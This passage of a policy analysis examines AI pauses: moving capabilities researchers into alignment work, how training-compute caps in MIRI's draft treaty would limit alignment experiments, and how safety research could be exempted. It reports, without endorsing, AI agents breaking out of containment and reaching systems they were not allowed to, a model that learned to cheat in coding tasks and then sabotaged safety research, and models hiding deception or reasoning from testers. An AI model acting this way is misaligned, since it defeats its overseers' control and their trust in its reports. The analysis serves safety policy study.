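What happened to the chips is less clear. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for post-training, as it normally would at that stage. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant pretence. An employee would be more likely to expose a lie about the delay than an announcement of something the company was half planning to do anyway. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could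 settle the question by comparing how the company used its chips before and during the delay. Neither company has to give alignment a set share of the freed chips, as it would under a safety-compute floor.

### What a capabilities researcher can do in alignment

The teams Anthropic drew on have skills that alignment research needs. In the Astra experiment, an engineer from an inference team could make the 20,000 runs faster and cheaper from the first day. Someone from a reinforcement-learning team could do most of the retraining, probably better than many alignment researchers.

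Other parts of the experiment would be harder for them. A capabilities researcher who trains a model to write better code can run the code to see whether it works. But a model trained to reason openly may score well only because it has learned what open reasoning looks like. It takes practice to design a test that can detect this, and to know which ideas have already failed. A newcomer could easily spend six weeks on a fix that an experienced colleague would reject in an afternoon.

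AI may be making this gap matter more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's hiring managers increasingly favor autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation skill. If AI agents write most of the code, a capabilities engineer can start producing alignment experiments quickly, even in an unfamiliar area. But her engineering skill becomes less of an advantage, and she still needs the judgment to choose the right experiment. The study covers the whole company, so alignment teams may differ.

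Training newcomers also takes time from the people who already understand the work. Frederick Brooks, who managed a huge software project at IBM, gave this rule in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Besides the time lost to training, everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

An invented example shows how that might work in an alignment team. Forty experienced researchers each supervise two newcomers, and each newcomer takes up a fifth of their supervisor's week. The 40 can now do the work of 24. If each newcomer does a tenth as much work as an experienced researcher in the first six weeks, the 80 newcomers add the work of 8. During those weeks, the team is three times its original size but its output has fallen from the work of 40 experienced researchers to that of 32.

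Suppose that after a year each newcomer does 70% as much as an experienced researcher and takes up only a twentieth of a supervisor's week. The original 40 then do the work of 36 and the newcomers add 56. The total is 92, which is more than double the original output from three times the staff.

These estimates may be too pessimistic. If the newcomers already know the company's models and tools, as Anthropic's do, they will learn faster than outside hires. Many could also work on well-defined engineering tasks that need little supervision, which is why a manager who wanted quick results would probably send most of them to security and monitoring.

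Even if new staff are fully trained, doubling the number of researchers may not double the output. Researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first, and two teams may unknowingly try the same one. Some work also has to happen in order, because nobody can test a fix for a failure until someone has found the failure. Economists sometimes model this by assuming that research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power below one. If the power is 0.6, doubling the staff produces about 52% more output, and doubling the output takes more than three times the staff. Nobody knows the right power for alignment research, and it could be close to one if the field has many promising untried ideas.

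### Using chips in place of people

A company could in principle reassign chips from a capabilities run to an alignment experiment within hours, though OpenAI's August pause showed that the experiment may have to wait for a secure environment. Finding enough good alignment experiments to run on them is harder.

In the week that Anthropic measured in July, about 6% of its research computing went to safety. If a pause moved the rest to safety, safety would have almost 17 times as much computing power, or more than eight times as much per person even if the safety staff doubled. Some safety researchers could use the extra computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team kept asking for chips and mostly didn't get them. A team that had to test its method on a small model could use a large one, and the Astra team could repeat its retraining 20 times to check that the result wasn't luck. But many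 experiments are small, and someone still has to think of them and interpret the results.

AI agents could use more of the freed chips by doing some of the thinking that alignment research requires. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors offered evidence that computing power can replace part of the work of human alignment researchers. They tested automated alignment researchers on ten target failures and included a comparison with ideas from 28 people. The test was small, and the comparison depends a lot on who the people were and how long they had. The agents also started from chosen targets, so they didn't have to notice a problem or decide that it mattered, which is a large part of a senior researcher's job.

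OpenAI's break-out tests have the same advantage. An agent either reaches the internet or it doesn't, so thousands of attempts can run without anyone arguing about which succeeded. Few alignment questions have answers that are so easy to check. An agent could report that a retrained model no longer deceives its users when the model has only become better at hiding the deception. People would have to check the agent's work, which might take nearly as long as doing it.

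Anthropic's employees already can't read everything their agents produce. By August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. If the agents produced twice as much and people read no faster, reading would take the whole week. Employees have built tools that show them what the agents are doing, so they don't have to read every line. That may be good enough for ordinary software, but it is riskier in alignment research, where a small flaw in an experiment can reverse the conclusion.

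The effect of a pause on this route depends on what it stops. A delay to pretraining leaves existing agents running and frees chips for more of them. A pause on tool use, like OpenAI's in September, would stop automated alignment research on the most capable models almost completely, because agents need tools to run experiments. A company could switch to older models, but they would probably be worse researchers. This makes a pause hard to design, because the agents that could do the most alignment research are also the most likely to do damage if they escape human control. A government would therefore have good reasons to stop their use in an emergency.

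If a long pause stopped capabilities from improving, the AI assistants that alignment researchers use would also stop getting better. They are now improving quickly. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. People could still learn to use the existing assistants better, perhaps for years, but it is unclear how much that would make up for the lost improvement.

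### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

A compulsory pause might also leave many capabilities researchers with skills they could no longer legally use at home. Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would work for hostile states. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

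In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq for a year or more. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing to go, and Ball and Gerber concluded that the grants reduced the risk of scientists going to work for these countries.

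This is encouraging, but the survey asked people what they might do, and the stem cell case showed that such answers can differ greatly from what people do. The scientists who won Western grants may also have already differed from the others. For example, someone with foreign colleagues and good English would find it easier to win a grant and might already have been less interested in moving to North Korea.

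The scientists also didn't have to change jobs completely. A physicist who took a grant was still doing physics, often at the same institute, and many worked on their civilian projects only part of the time. Nobody required them to become experts in disarmament. If the aim is to keep capabilities researchers out of secret AI projects, a pause could similarly include funding for them to do useful work they are already good at, such as building AI tools for medicine with existing models, without requiring them to do alignment research.

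That would help alignment indirectly, by preserving the time a pause was meant to gain, but it wouldn't add researchers to the field. It could even compete for money with efforts to recruit alignment researchers, since the people most worth keeping out of a secret project are the best capabilities researchers, who may not be the most suited to alignment.

A fund for AI researchers would also be expensive. A modest Western grant could mean a lot to a Russian scientist in the 1990s because Russian salaries had fallen so far, but AI researchers are used to AI company pay, and a secret project might outbid the fund. Persuading most of them wouldn't be enough. If a pause affected 1,000 leading capabilities researchers and even 5% joined the secret project, it would have 50 of them.

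The centre also depended on the governments that ran it. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw and left in 2015, after which the headquarters moved to Kazakhstan. A fund for AI researchers would have to outlast changes of government if the pause were meant to last for decades.

### From six weeks to several years

Anthropic's moves show that a company can quickly reassign more than 100 technical staff without cutting their pay or ending its sales. OpenAI's break-out tests show that the company can find a safety use for a lot of computing power within weeks. But both companies chose which work to stop, and Anthropic could choose a stage that left most of its research running.

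The companies that paused in 2026 also chose their own conditions for resuming. OpenAI stopped because its models had accessed systems they weren't supposed to, so it put much of its effort into the better containment it needed before it could resume. This makes the 2026 pauses a poor guide to what would happen under a law that required evidence of alignment before companies could resume training. Such a law might draw far more people into alignment research.

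A longer pause makes retraining staff more worthwhile, but they may be less willing to stay in alignment for all of it. In the invented team of 120, six weeks is long enough to train newcomers but not to benefit from their work, so a manager who expects a short pause is right to leave most people where they are or give them work they can do immediately. In a pause of five years, the newcomers' work would be worth many times the effort of training them. But a reinforcement-learning engineer who is happy to help with alignment until January may not want to do it for five years, particularly if her shares have lost value and she joined the company to build new models.

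Some better evidence should come soon. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January and most of the people it moved to alignment go back to their old teams, a December count would overstate what alignment research gained. If many are still working on alignment in the summer, with new models in training and rivals close behind, that would be a good sign that capabilities researchers can switch to alignment and that a company will let them.

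## Whether alignment experiments fit under proposed training caps

A legal or treaty cap on training computation could stop a team from running an alignment experiment even if it has the people and chips to do so. But most alignment experiments published in 2025 and 2026 are small enough that even a very strict cap would either not restrict them or allow them with permission. The exceptions look a lot like what frontier companies do to build their products.

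### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty that MIRI drafted in November 2025 is one of the strictest detailed proposals, so an experiment that fits under its limits would fit under most others. Scher and colleagues propose these:

| Limit | What it applies to | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | The run needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training | Banned |
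| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Banned |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one place or networked together | The chips must be in a declared, monitored site |

Alignment researchers usually work on models that already exist, so the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training matters most to them. The draft counts any training of a model older than the treaty as post-training. A team that retrained one of today's models would get a tenth of the computation allowed to a team that built a new one from scratch. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many had open weights, and a treaty could prevent large changes to those models but not their use.

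They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They set the general ban slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They describe all the numbers as best guesses.

To get approval for a run, a developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and agree in writing. They would also check that the run used only techniques on an approved list.

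One monitoring rule could cause trouble for alignment research in particular. The treaty's technical body can order a pause if a monitored run shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. But alignment researchers often train models to behave badly on purpose, to study the cause or test a fix. If such an experiment were large enough to be monitored, its success would give the body grounds to pause it.

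Other proposals leave much more room. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling on training runs, ten times MIRI's. The gap is far wider for clusters, where the paper's example limit is 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, compared with MIRI's 16.

### Estimating the FLOP of an experiment

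The usual estimate of training computation, 6 × parameters × tokens, counts arithmetic operations. For each token, a model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Running a model without training it takes only the first two operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate counts only those.

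The retraining step of the Astra experiment described at the start shows how little compute such work can use. The team had 20,000 runs of 5,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's size, but if it had 200 billion active parameters, training once on all that text would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The team could do this about 80 times before reaching 10^22 FLOP. The 20,000 runs are inference, so they don't count towards the cap.

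The same formula gives the largest new model that a cap allows, if researchers follow the common rule of thumb of training on about 20 tokens per parameter. They could build a model of about 9 billion parameters without approval and one of about 90 billion with it. A cap of 10^25 would allow about 290 billion. Developers now often train smaller models on many more tokens, which makes a model better for its size but uses more of the allowance.

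### Sixteen chips

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the treaty uses for counting, so 16 of them can do 1.58 × 10^16 a second. At full speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. Real training runs at perhaps 40% of full speed, so it would take 18 days. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP would take six months and 10^24 would take five years.

That is roughly what Scher and colleagues intended. People outside the monitored sites could reach the level of training compute that needs approval, but would find it impractical to reach the banned level. The cluster limit would restrict a research group with only 16 chips well before the cap did. The group could legally retrain a model with 5 × 10^21 FLOP without approval, but the job would take nine days. Repeating it five times to check an odd result would take another month and a half.

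Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026), which examines how someone might train a model across many small hidden clusters, extended the limit to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The standard way to retrain every parameter of a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for about 80 billion parameters. The weights alone of the top open models take up around 1,000 gigabytes, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Sixteen H100s could just about run such a model but not retrain it in full, however brief the training. Researchers can avoid some of this memory use by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged, as many already do.

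A group that needs more than 16 chips would have to use a monitored site. This would change little for many people, because they already rent chips in somebody else's data centre. Under the draft, private owners would keep their chips, and those whose clusters had to move could still use them remotely. Training below 10^22 FLOP at a monitored site would still need no approval.

But Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body slow the connections between chips so that they can run models but not train them. The body would have to keep chips switched off if it couldn't verify their use. An alignment experiment could therefore comply with every FLOP limit and still have no chips available to run it.

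A cluster limit this low is also hard to enforce. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The 16-chip limit is about 600 times lower, so inspectors would have to rely on other evidence, such as sales records and informants. Because secret projects might ignore a limit that universities would obey, it would hinder some alignment research without improving safety much. But MIRI argued in April that secretly training a frontier-scale model on such small clusters would take tens of thousands of them, and that whistleblowers, surprise inspections or the initial search for chips would very probably expose the operation.

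Some pauses would restrict chips so tightly that FLOP limits would hardly matter. In the halt Holliday described, for example, factories would switch to making chips that can only run existing models. Three Berkeley academics argue for such a switch in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They would also gradually retire the chips that can train models, and build a model's parameters into some of the new ones. Once the old chips were gone, even a tiny fine-tune would be impossible outside the special research sites they propose. Researchers might also be unable to read the internal activity of a model built into a chip.

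### What real experiments take

The experiments that need the least computing power train a flaw into a model and observe the effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security holes. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a chosen set of questions. The largest open model in the study had 32 billion parameters. If each example was about 500 tokens long, fine-tuning it took about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in under two minutes.

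Interpretability can take much more computation. One popular method trains a separate small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's internal activity into parts that a person can understand. A well-known but now dated example is Gemma Scope, released in 2024, for which Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of these networks on its Gemma 2 models. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

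Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, has over a trillion parameters across all its networks. If each network trained on 8 billion tokens, training them all would take about 5 × 10^22 floating-point operations. Training a single large network of 10 billion parameters would take only 5 × 10^20.

Compute is hardest to estimate for reinforcement learning on large models, because the companies that do most of it don't publish the sizes of their models. For example, outsiders can't work out how many FLOP Anthropic researchers used in late 2025 when they trained a model in coding environments where it could cheat. The researchers found that once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage safety research.

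The best public guide to the scale is a capabilities run, the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025. R1-Zero is a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters, and its training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the model learned from about 53 billion tokens and the training used about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

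The last kind of experiment trains a model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data to test whether the model would stay ignorant of the subject. It resisted learning the subject through 300 million tokens of further training, though it could still use dangerous information given in its prompt. Training each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11), or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

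*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., January 2026) used models of the same size and found that training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave worse, while text about well-behaved AI has the opposite effect.

OpenAI filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

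| Experiment | FLOP (all estimates) | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on flawed code (Betley and colleagues) | 6 × 10^17 | Free |
| One large network for reading a model's internal activity (Gemma Scope 2) | 5 × 10^20 | Free |
| All of Gemma Scope 2 | 5 × 10^22 | Free if each network counts separately, otherwise needs approval |
| Reinforcement learning on a large model (DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for scale) | 1.2 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
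| Pretraining one model without dangerous data (O'Brien and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Pretraining one model on stories of good or bad AI (Tice and colleagues) | About 2 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Pretraining a near-frontier model without dangerous data (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) | 5 × 10^24 | Banned |

The estimates for the fine-tune and the interpretability networks could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing whether they fit under the caps. The R1-Zero estimate is so close to 10^22 that a slightly shorter average response would put the run below that threshold and leave it unrestricted.

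Whether Gemma Scope 2 would need approval depends on how officials read the rules. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, and Gemma Scope 2's networks leave the model they study unchanged. But each is itself a small neural network, so a strict official might still count its training. Even then, no one would need approval unless officials added together the training runs of about 20 of the largest networks. They would have some basis for grouping related runs, because the draft counts a large search over many training settings as training.

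Only experiments on pretraining need approval. Training one model at this scale isn't very expensive. It takes about 16,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. But a useful study needs several models, including an unfiltered one for comparison. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would want to see that model's training data too, including the text about biological threats.

Of the runs in the table, the treaty would clearly ban only gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI product with a built-in safety measure. A researcher couldn't train a model at that scale to test whether filtering still works, but with approval she could run the test with up to a fifth of the computation and extrapolate.

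These examples probably understate how much caps would restrict the companies, because small experiments are the ones that outsiders can do and that authors describe in full. The earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing for safety was $350 million in half a year. At $2.50 an H100-hour and 40% use, that buys about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for 20,000 runs that each just reach the approval threshold, or one run at 200 times the ban's threshold, though much of it surely goes to inference, which the cap doesn't cover. Anthropic hasn't published the split. But it is working on the pretraining data for its next model to make that model better aligned, and any cap near 10^24 FLOP would stop both that work and the model.

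### Counting text that a model generates for itself

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and is then trained on them. Generating the answers is inference, but it happens during training, and the draft's definition of a training run may or may not include it. The definition covers any "computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and mentions reinforcement learning by name, so the whole cycle could count, but it could also be read to cover only the steps that change the parameters.

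If a model learns once from every token it writes, counting the compute used for writing raises the total by a third, because writing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six. The estimate for R1-Zero would rise from 1.2 × 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the run would need approval either way. A run with 8 × 10^22 FLOP of learning would go from allowed to banned.

The difference grows if researchers discard most of the model's answers. If they train it on only one in ten, generating the answers takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used in training, and the full count is more than four times the narrow one. Alignment experiments may well discard most answers. To train a model out of a rare kind of deception, researchers first have to get it to deceive, which could take thousands of attempts for each useful example. Many experiments also use a second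 model to judge the answers, and the computation it uses to read them could count too.

A regulator has good reason to count all the computation used to generate training text. Otherwise, a company could use a huge amount of computation to search for excellent answers, then a little to train a model on them, and so make a much more capable model without exceeding the cap. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes counting the computation used to prepare the data for a fine-tune, plus all the computation that trained the original model.

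Under MIRI's limits, that second rule would ban even Betley's two-minute experiment if someone ran it on DeepSeek-V3, because training that model took three times the permitted total before any fine-tuning. Aguirre's own cap is 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so his plan would leave plenty of room for such experiments. How compute is counted can therefore matter as much as the size of the cap.

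Inspectors would also have to measure FLOP, and those who knew only how many chips ran and for how long might suspect a violation where there was none. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours. At full speed, those chips could have done 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the post-training ban. An estimate based on tokens is about a twentieth of that, even including the FLOP used to generate answers. Chips spend much of their time waiting when a model writes long answers. An alignment team doing reinforcement learning would therefore need to keep good logs.

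### Limits that move

A cap that leaves room for alignment research in its first year may not do so later. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by between three and 60 times a year, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability down. The 10^24 ban would fall below the 2.3 × 10^22 used in the filtering experiment in about three and a half years at the low estimate, and in 11 months at the high one. MIRI's draft would restrict research on better algorithms partly to avoid this, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly.

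Some experiments would shrink along with the cap. If a researcher needs a model that can write working code, better methods let her train one with less computation. But if she wants to know how a 7-billion-parameter model responds to a change in 550 billion tokens of data, she can't make the run smaller without changing the question.

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk, so a team might have to stop a training run that was permitted when it began. After 30 days, the change would need approval from the United States and China.

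*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests raising the cap once the parties have met an agreed condition. If that condition were progress in alignment, the largest experiments would become legal after researchers had shown that the smaller ones worked.

### Large experiments and strong models

One complaint about training caps is that they would hold back alignment research by forbidding large experiments. The table suggests that this is a real problem for pretraining at close to frontier scale and for long reinforcement-learning runs on the biggest models, but not for most published work. For example, repeating R1-Zero's training on a model with ten times as many active parameters would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just over MIRI's limit for post-training.

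Belrose makes the other complaint, that researchers need to study models more capable than any that exist. This has little to do with the size of an experiment. Betley and colleagues could run their fine-tune on a far more capable model within almost any cap, if somebody had already built the model. A table of FLOP can't show whether they would learn something from it that they can't learn from today's models.

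MIRI's draft treaty would clearly prevent the stronger models, which is its purpose. The 10^24 ban and the limits on algorithms would keep new models well behind today's best, and the 10^23 limit would stop anyone from improving today's best by much. A looser exemption for large alignment experiments would satisfy Belrose only if it also let someone train a more capable model to experiment on.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a cap on computation alone would still let models improve through better data and algorithms. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would produce a model about as capable as a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would today. Alignment researchers would get more capable models to study, though more slowly than without a cap, and so would everyone else.

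The strongest existing models might also become harder to study. Barnett would leave inference on existing models unrestricted because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of catastrophically dangerous includes any model that can substantially help to build a dangerous one, and Anthropic says that Claude already leads about a quarter of the work on its successors. If governments decided that the best models of 2026 met this definition, Barnett's plan would require them to monitor inference too, even on small clusters. The 20,000 runs in the Astra experiment, which use no training computation, would then need a monitored site and probably an official's permission to use the model.

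## Whether safety research can be exempted without opening a loophole

Under a strict cap, the larger alignment experiments would need an exemption, and somebody would have to decide which ones qualify. This is hard to judge because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company that wants to keep improving its models has a reason to call the work safety research. Whoever decides could therefore let capabilities research through or block alignment research that resembles it.

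### Methods with two effects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research and became a way to make better products. People compare two of a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to give answers scores that predict these choices, then train the first model to produce high-scoring answers. The predicted chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is usually 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are their scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher.

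In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, with about 900 human judgements. The method appealed to people worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, because nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) applied it to GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a given text, the retrained model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People also preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Late that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

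An official deciding in 2017 whether to exempt research on reinforcement learning from human feedback would have seen a good safety argument and a demonstration of a simulated figure doing backflips. Approving the research would have helped create a huge commercial product, but refusing would have deprived the field of a method that companies still use to make models behave as intended.

Test scores don't reliably separate the two effects either. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' results on standard tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 no relation. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it was about 0.8. Around half of the safety benchmarks followed general capability closely,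 so a company could raise its scores on them just by building a bigger model. Others, including some tests of bias, hardly followed it. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were usually more dangerous.

An exemption for any work that raises a safety score would therefore let a lot of ordinary capabilities research through. The study compares different models, though, so it doesn't show how a particular method affects a single model. A new training method could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it better at anything else.

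Some later tests better separate safety from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), many of the same researchers asked a model what it believed, then pressured it to say something else and checked whether it contradicted itself. Larger models knew more but weren't more honest. A regulator could ask a team to show that its method improved a score like this one while barely changing a broad index of capability. But the team could only show this after running the experiment, and most exemptions have to be granted before then.

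### A new method under MIRI's treaty

Scher and colleagues want the world to work on alignment during the halt, and one of their possible conditions for ending the halt is a strong alignment field with a years-long record of success. But no article in their draft treaty exempts alignment research by name.

Article IV lets the treaty's technical body authorise exemptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. An exemption can permit a supervised training run above the size generally banned, or make approval the default for a smaller run. Safety evaluations test models, but much alignment research involves training them, so most alignment experiments big enough to need approval would have to qualify under the open-ended last category.

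Article VIII applies to research of any size. It restricts improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed. Officials would class each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning it may continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted, but alignment research is mostly about general-purpose models.

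The commentary on Article VIII is broader than the article itself, saying that the ban would need to cover all research that *might* make AI more capable or cheaper to train. RLHF would clearly have fallen under the commentary, and arguably under the article too. The FLOP thresholds would not have restricted it, because the largest reinforcement-learning run Ouyang and colleagues reported took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the amount that needs approval.

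Suppose the team studying Astra's reasoning invents a reward based on how well a weaker model can predict Astra's answer from its written reasoning. Astra's reward is higher when the prediction is right, which reduces its incentive to leave out steps. Under the draft treaty, the method would go through several stages.

1. The team asks the technical body whether the idea is restricted. Nobody knows yet, because a model that writes out every step might also catch more of its own mistakes.
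2. If officials don't restrict it, the team runs a small trial. At around 10^20 FLOP, this needs no approval and can use any technique.
3. The trial succeeds. The model hides much less of its reasoning, and it also solves 8% more mathematics problems. Article IX tells each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries of restricted methods. If officials consider 8% significant, they could let the team continue under monitoring, or they could prohibit the work and stop it from publishing a method that everyone needs.
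4. If the work survives, the team wants to try the method on a much larger model, using 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That run needs approval, and the new reward isn't on the list of approved techniques. The technical body can add it, but either government can veto the addition. Inspectors from both countries must then approve the run itself.
5. During the run, the team may make only small changes that the technical body has approved beforehand. If it sees something unexpected and wants to redesign the reward, it probably has to apply again.

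The fourth stage alone needs four consents, two from each country. If each had an independent 85% chance, the team would get all four about half the time. The real odds would be better, since a government that has just agreed to list a method will probably let someone use it. But officials would want evidence that the method is harmless on large models before listing it, and the team can't collect that evidence until the method is listed. Officials could get round this by listing a method for one team and one run.

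An exemption under Article IV might not help researchers test new alignment methods. It can raise the size limit or presume approval, but a separate paragraph limits runs above the approval threshold to listed techniques. A new alignment method is unfamiliar by definition, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method in such a run as a sign of restricted research.

The list would also be easier to enforce on honest researchers than on dishonest ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes ways to keep new algorithms off monitored chips, but these can't stop someone from developing and using them in a secret data centre. The paper adds that improvements to training data could be hard to detect. Filtering dangerous biology out of the data is an alignment method that a team could probably use without a dispute over the list, but a company could just as quietly choose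 data that makes its model more capable.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they support it here because better methods would gradually make the cap ineffective. By their reasoning, wrongly blocking an alignment method would lose some time, out of the decades the treaty is meant to provide, while wrongly approving a capabilities method could use up those decades. That justifies a strict rule for large runs, but it is a weaker reason to keep a promising alignment method from other researchers when publishing it would add little to capabilities.

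### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed enforcing its safety minimum by requiring companies to publish what they did with the computing power reserved for safety. That would spare regulators most of these judgements.

A company could disguise capabilities research as safety research, but if it had to publish the results, its competitors could use them too. Under one proposal, companies would start by spending a minimum of about 5% of their computing power on safety research, a share small enough to do little harm even if it all went to capabilities. They would publish the results and code of every job counted toward this minimum, apart from exceptions agreed beforehand, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more, and the auditors would check the full records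 to make sure that companies published any capability gains. Once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to something like 25%. Companies could also meet it by donating computing power to safety nonprofits.

Anthropic reported using 6% of its research computing for safety, which would be roughly 4% of all its computing. A 5% floor would require slightly more than that, and a 25% floor would require about six times as much.

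Publication weakens the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it. The group reasons that a company doing capabilities research this way would pay all the cost and share the benefit. But the floor requires the company to use those chips for published research anyway, so it saves nothing by choosing an honest safety experiment over a disguised capabilities project. If the disguised project improved every company's models enough to bring each of them $50 million in extra sales, and the honest experiment brought in nothing, the company would still prefer the disguised project, even though it would gain no lead over its rivals, which is probably what it most wants.

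Honest safety research can also raise capabilities. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% to safety advances capabilities as much as devoting an extra 5% to them directly. The company in that scenario openly devotes 5% to capabilities, so the exemption would double the effective total. Publishing the research would then spread the gains to every developer, including those in countries without a slowdown. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish in full, such as a reliable method for making a model deceive its testers.

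Another weakness, which the group itself raises, is that a company might keep its production code and best algorithms out of the safety experiments, because publishing them would give them to competitors. Alignment researchers would then have plenty of chips but only a simplified copy of the system that customers and staff use. In the Astra experiment, for instance, OpenAI might provide an older reinforcement-learning program. If Astra hides its reasoning because of some detail in the newer program, the team would never find the cause. The pre-approved exceptions are meant to help with this, but a company could also use any of them to hide capabilities research.

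As an alternative, the group suggests keeping the research private and having auditors judge it. They would check that the work was really safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor according to the size of those gains. Researchers could use production code, but the regulator would again have to make the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid. That judgement would at least be easier than predicting the effects of an untried method, because the regulator would have access to the records and know the results.

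Incentives could achieve some of what a fixed share would. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes that government set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely risky. Companies that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research towards work that makes further automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. If an official misclassified an alignment project, the team might lose a subsidy but could continue its work. But a rich company could also accept the cost and continue its capabilities research.

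### Chips that can't train

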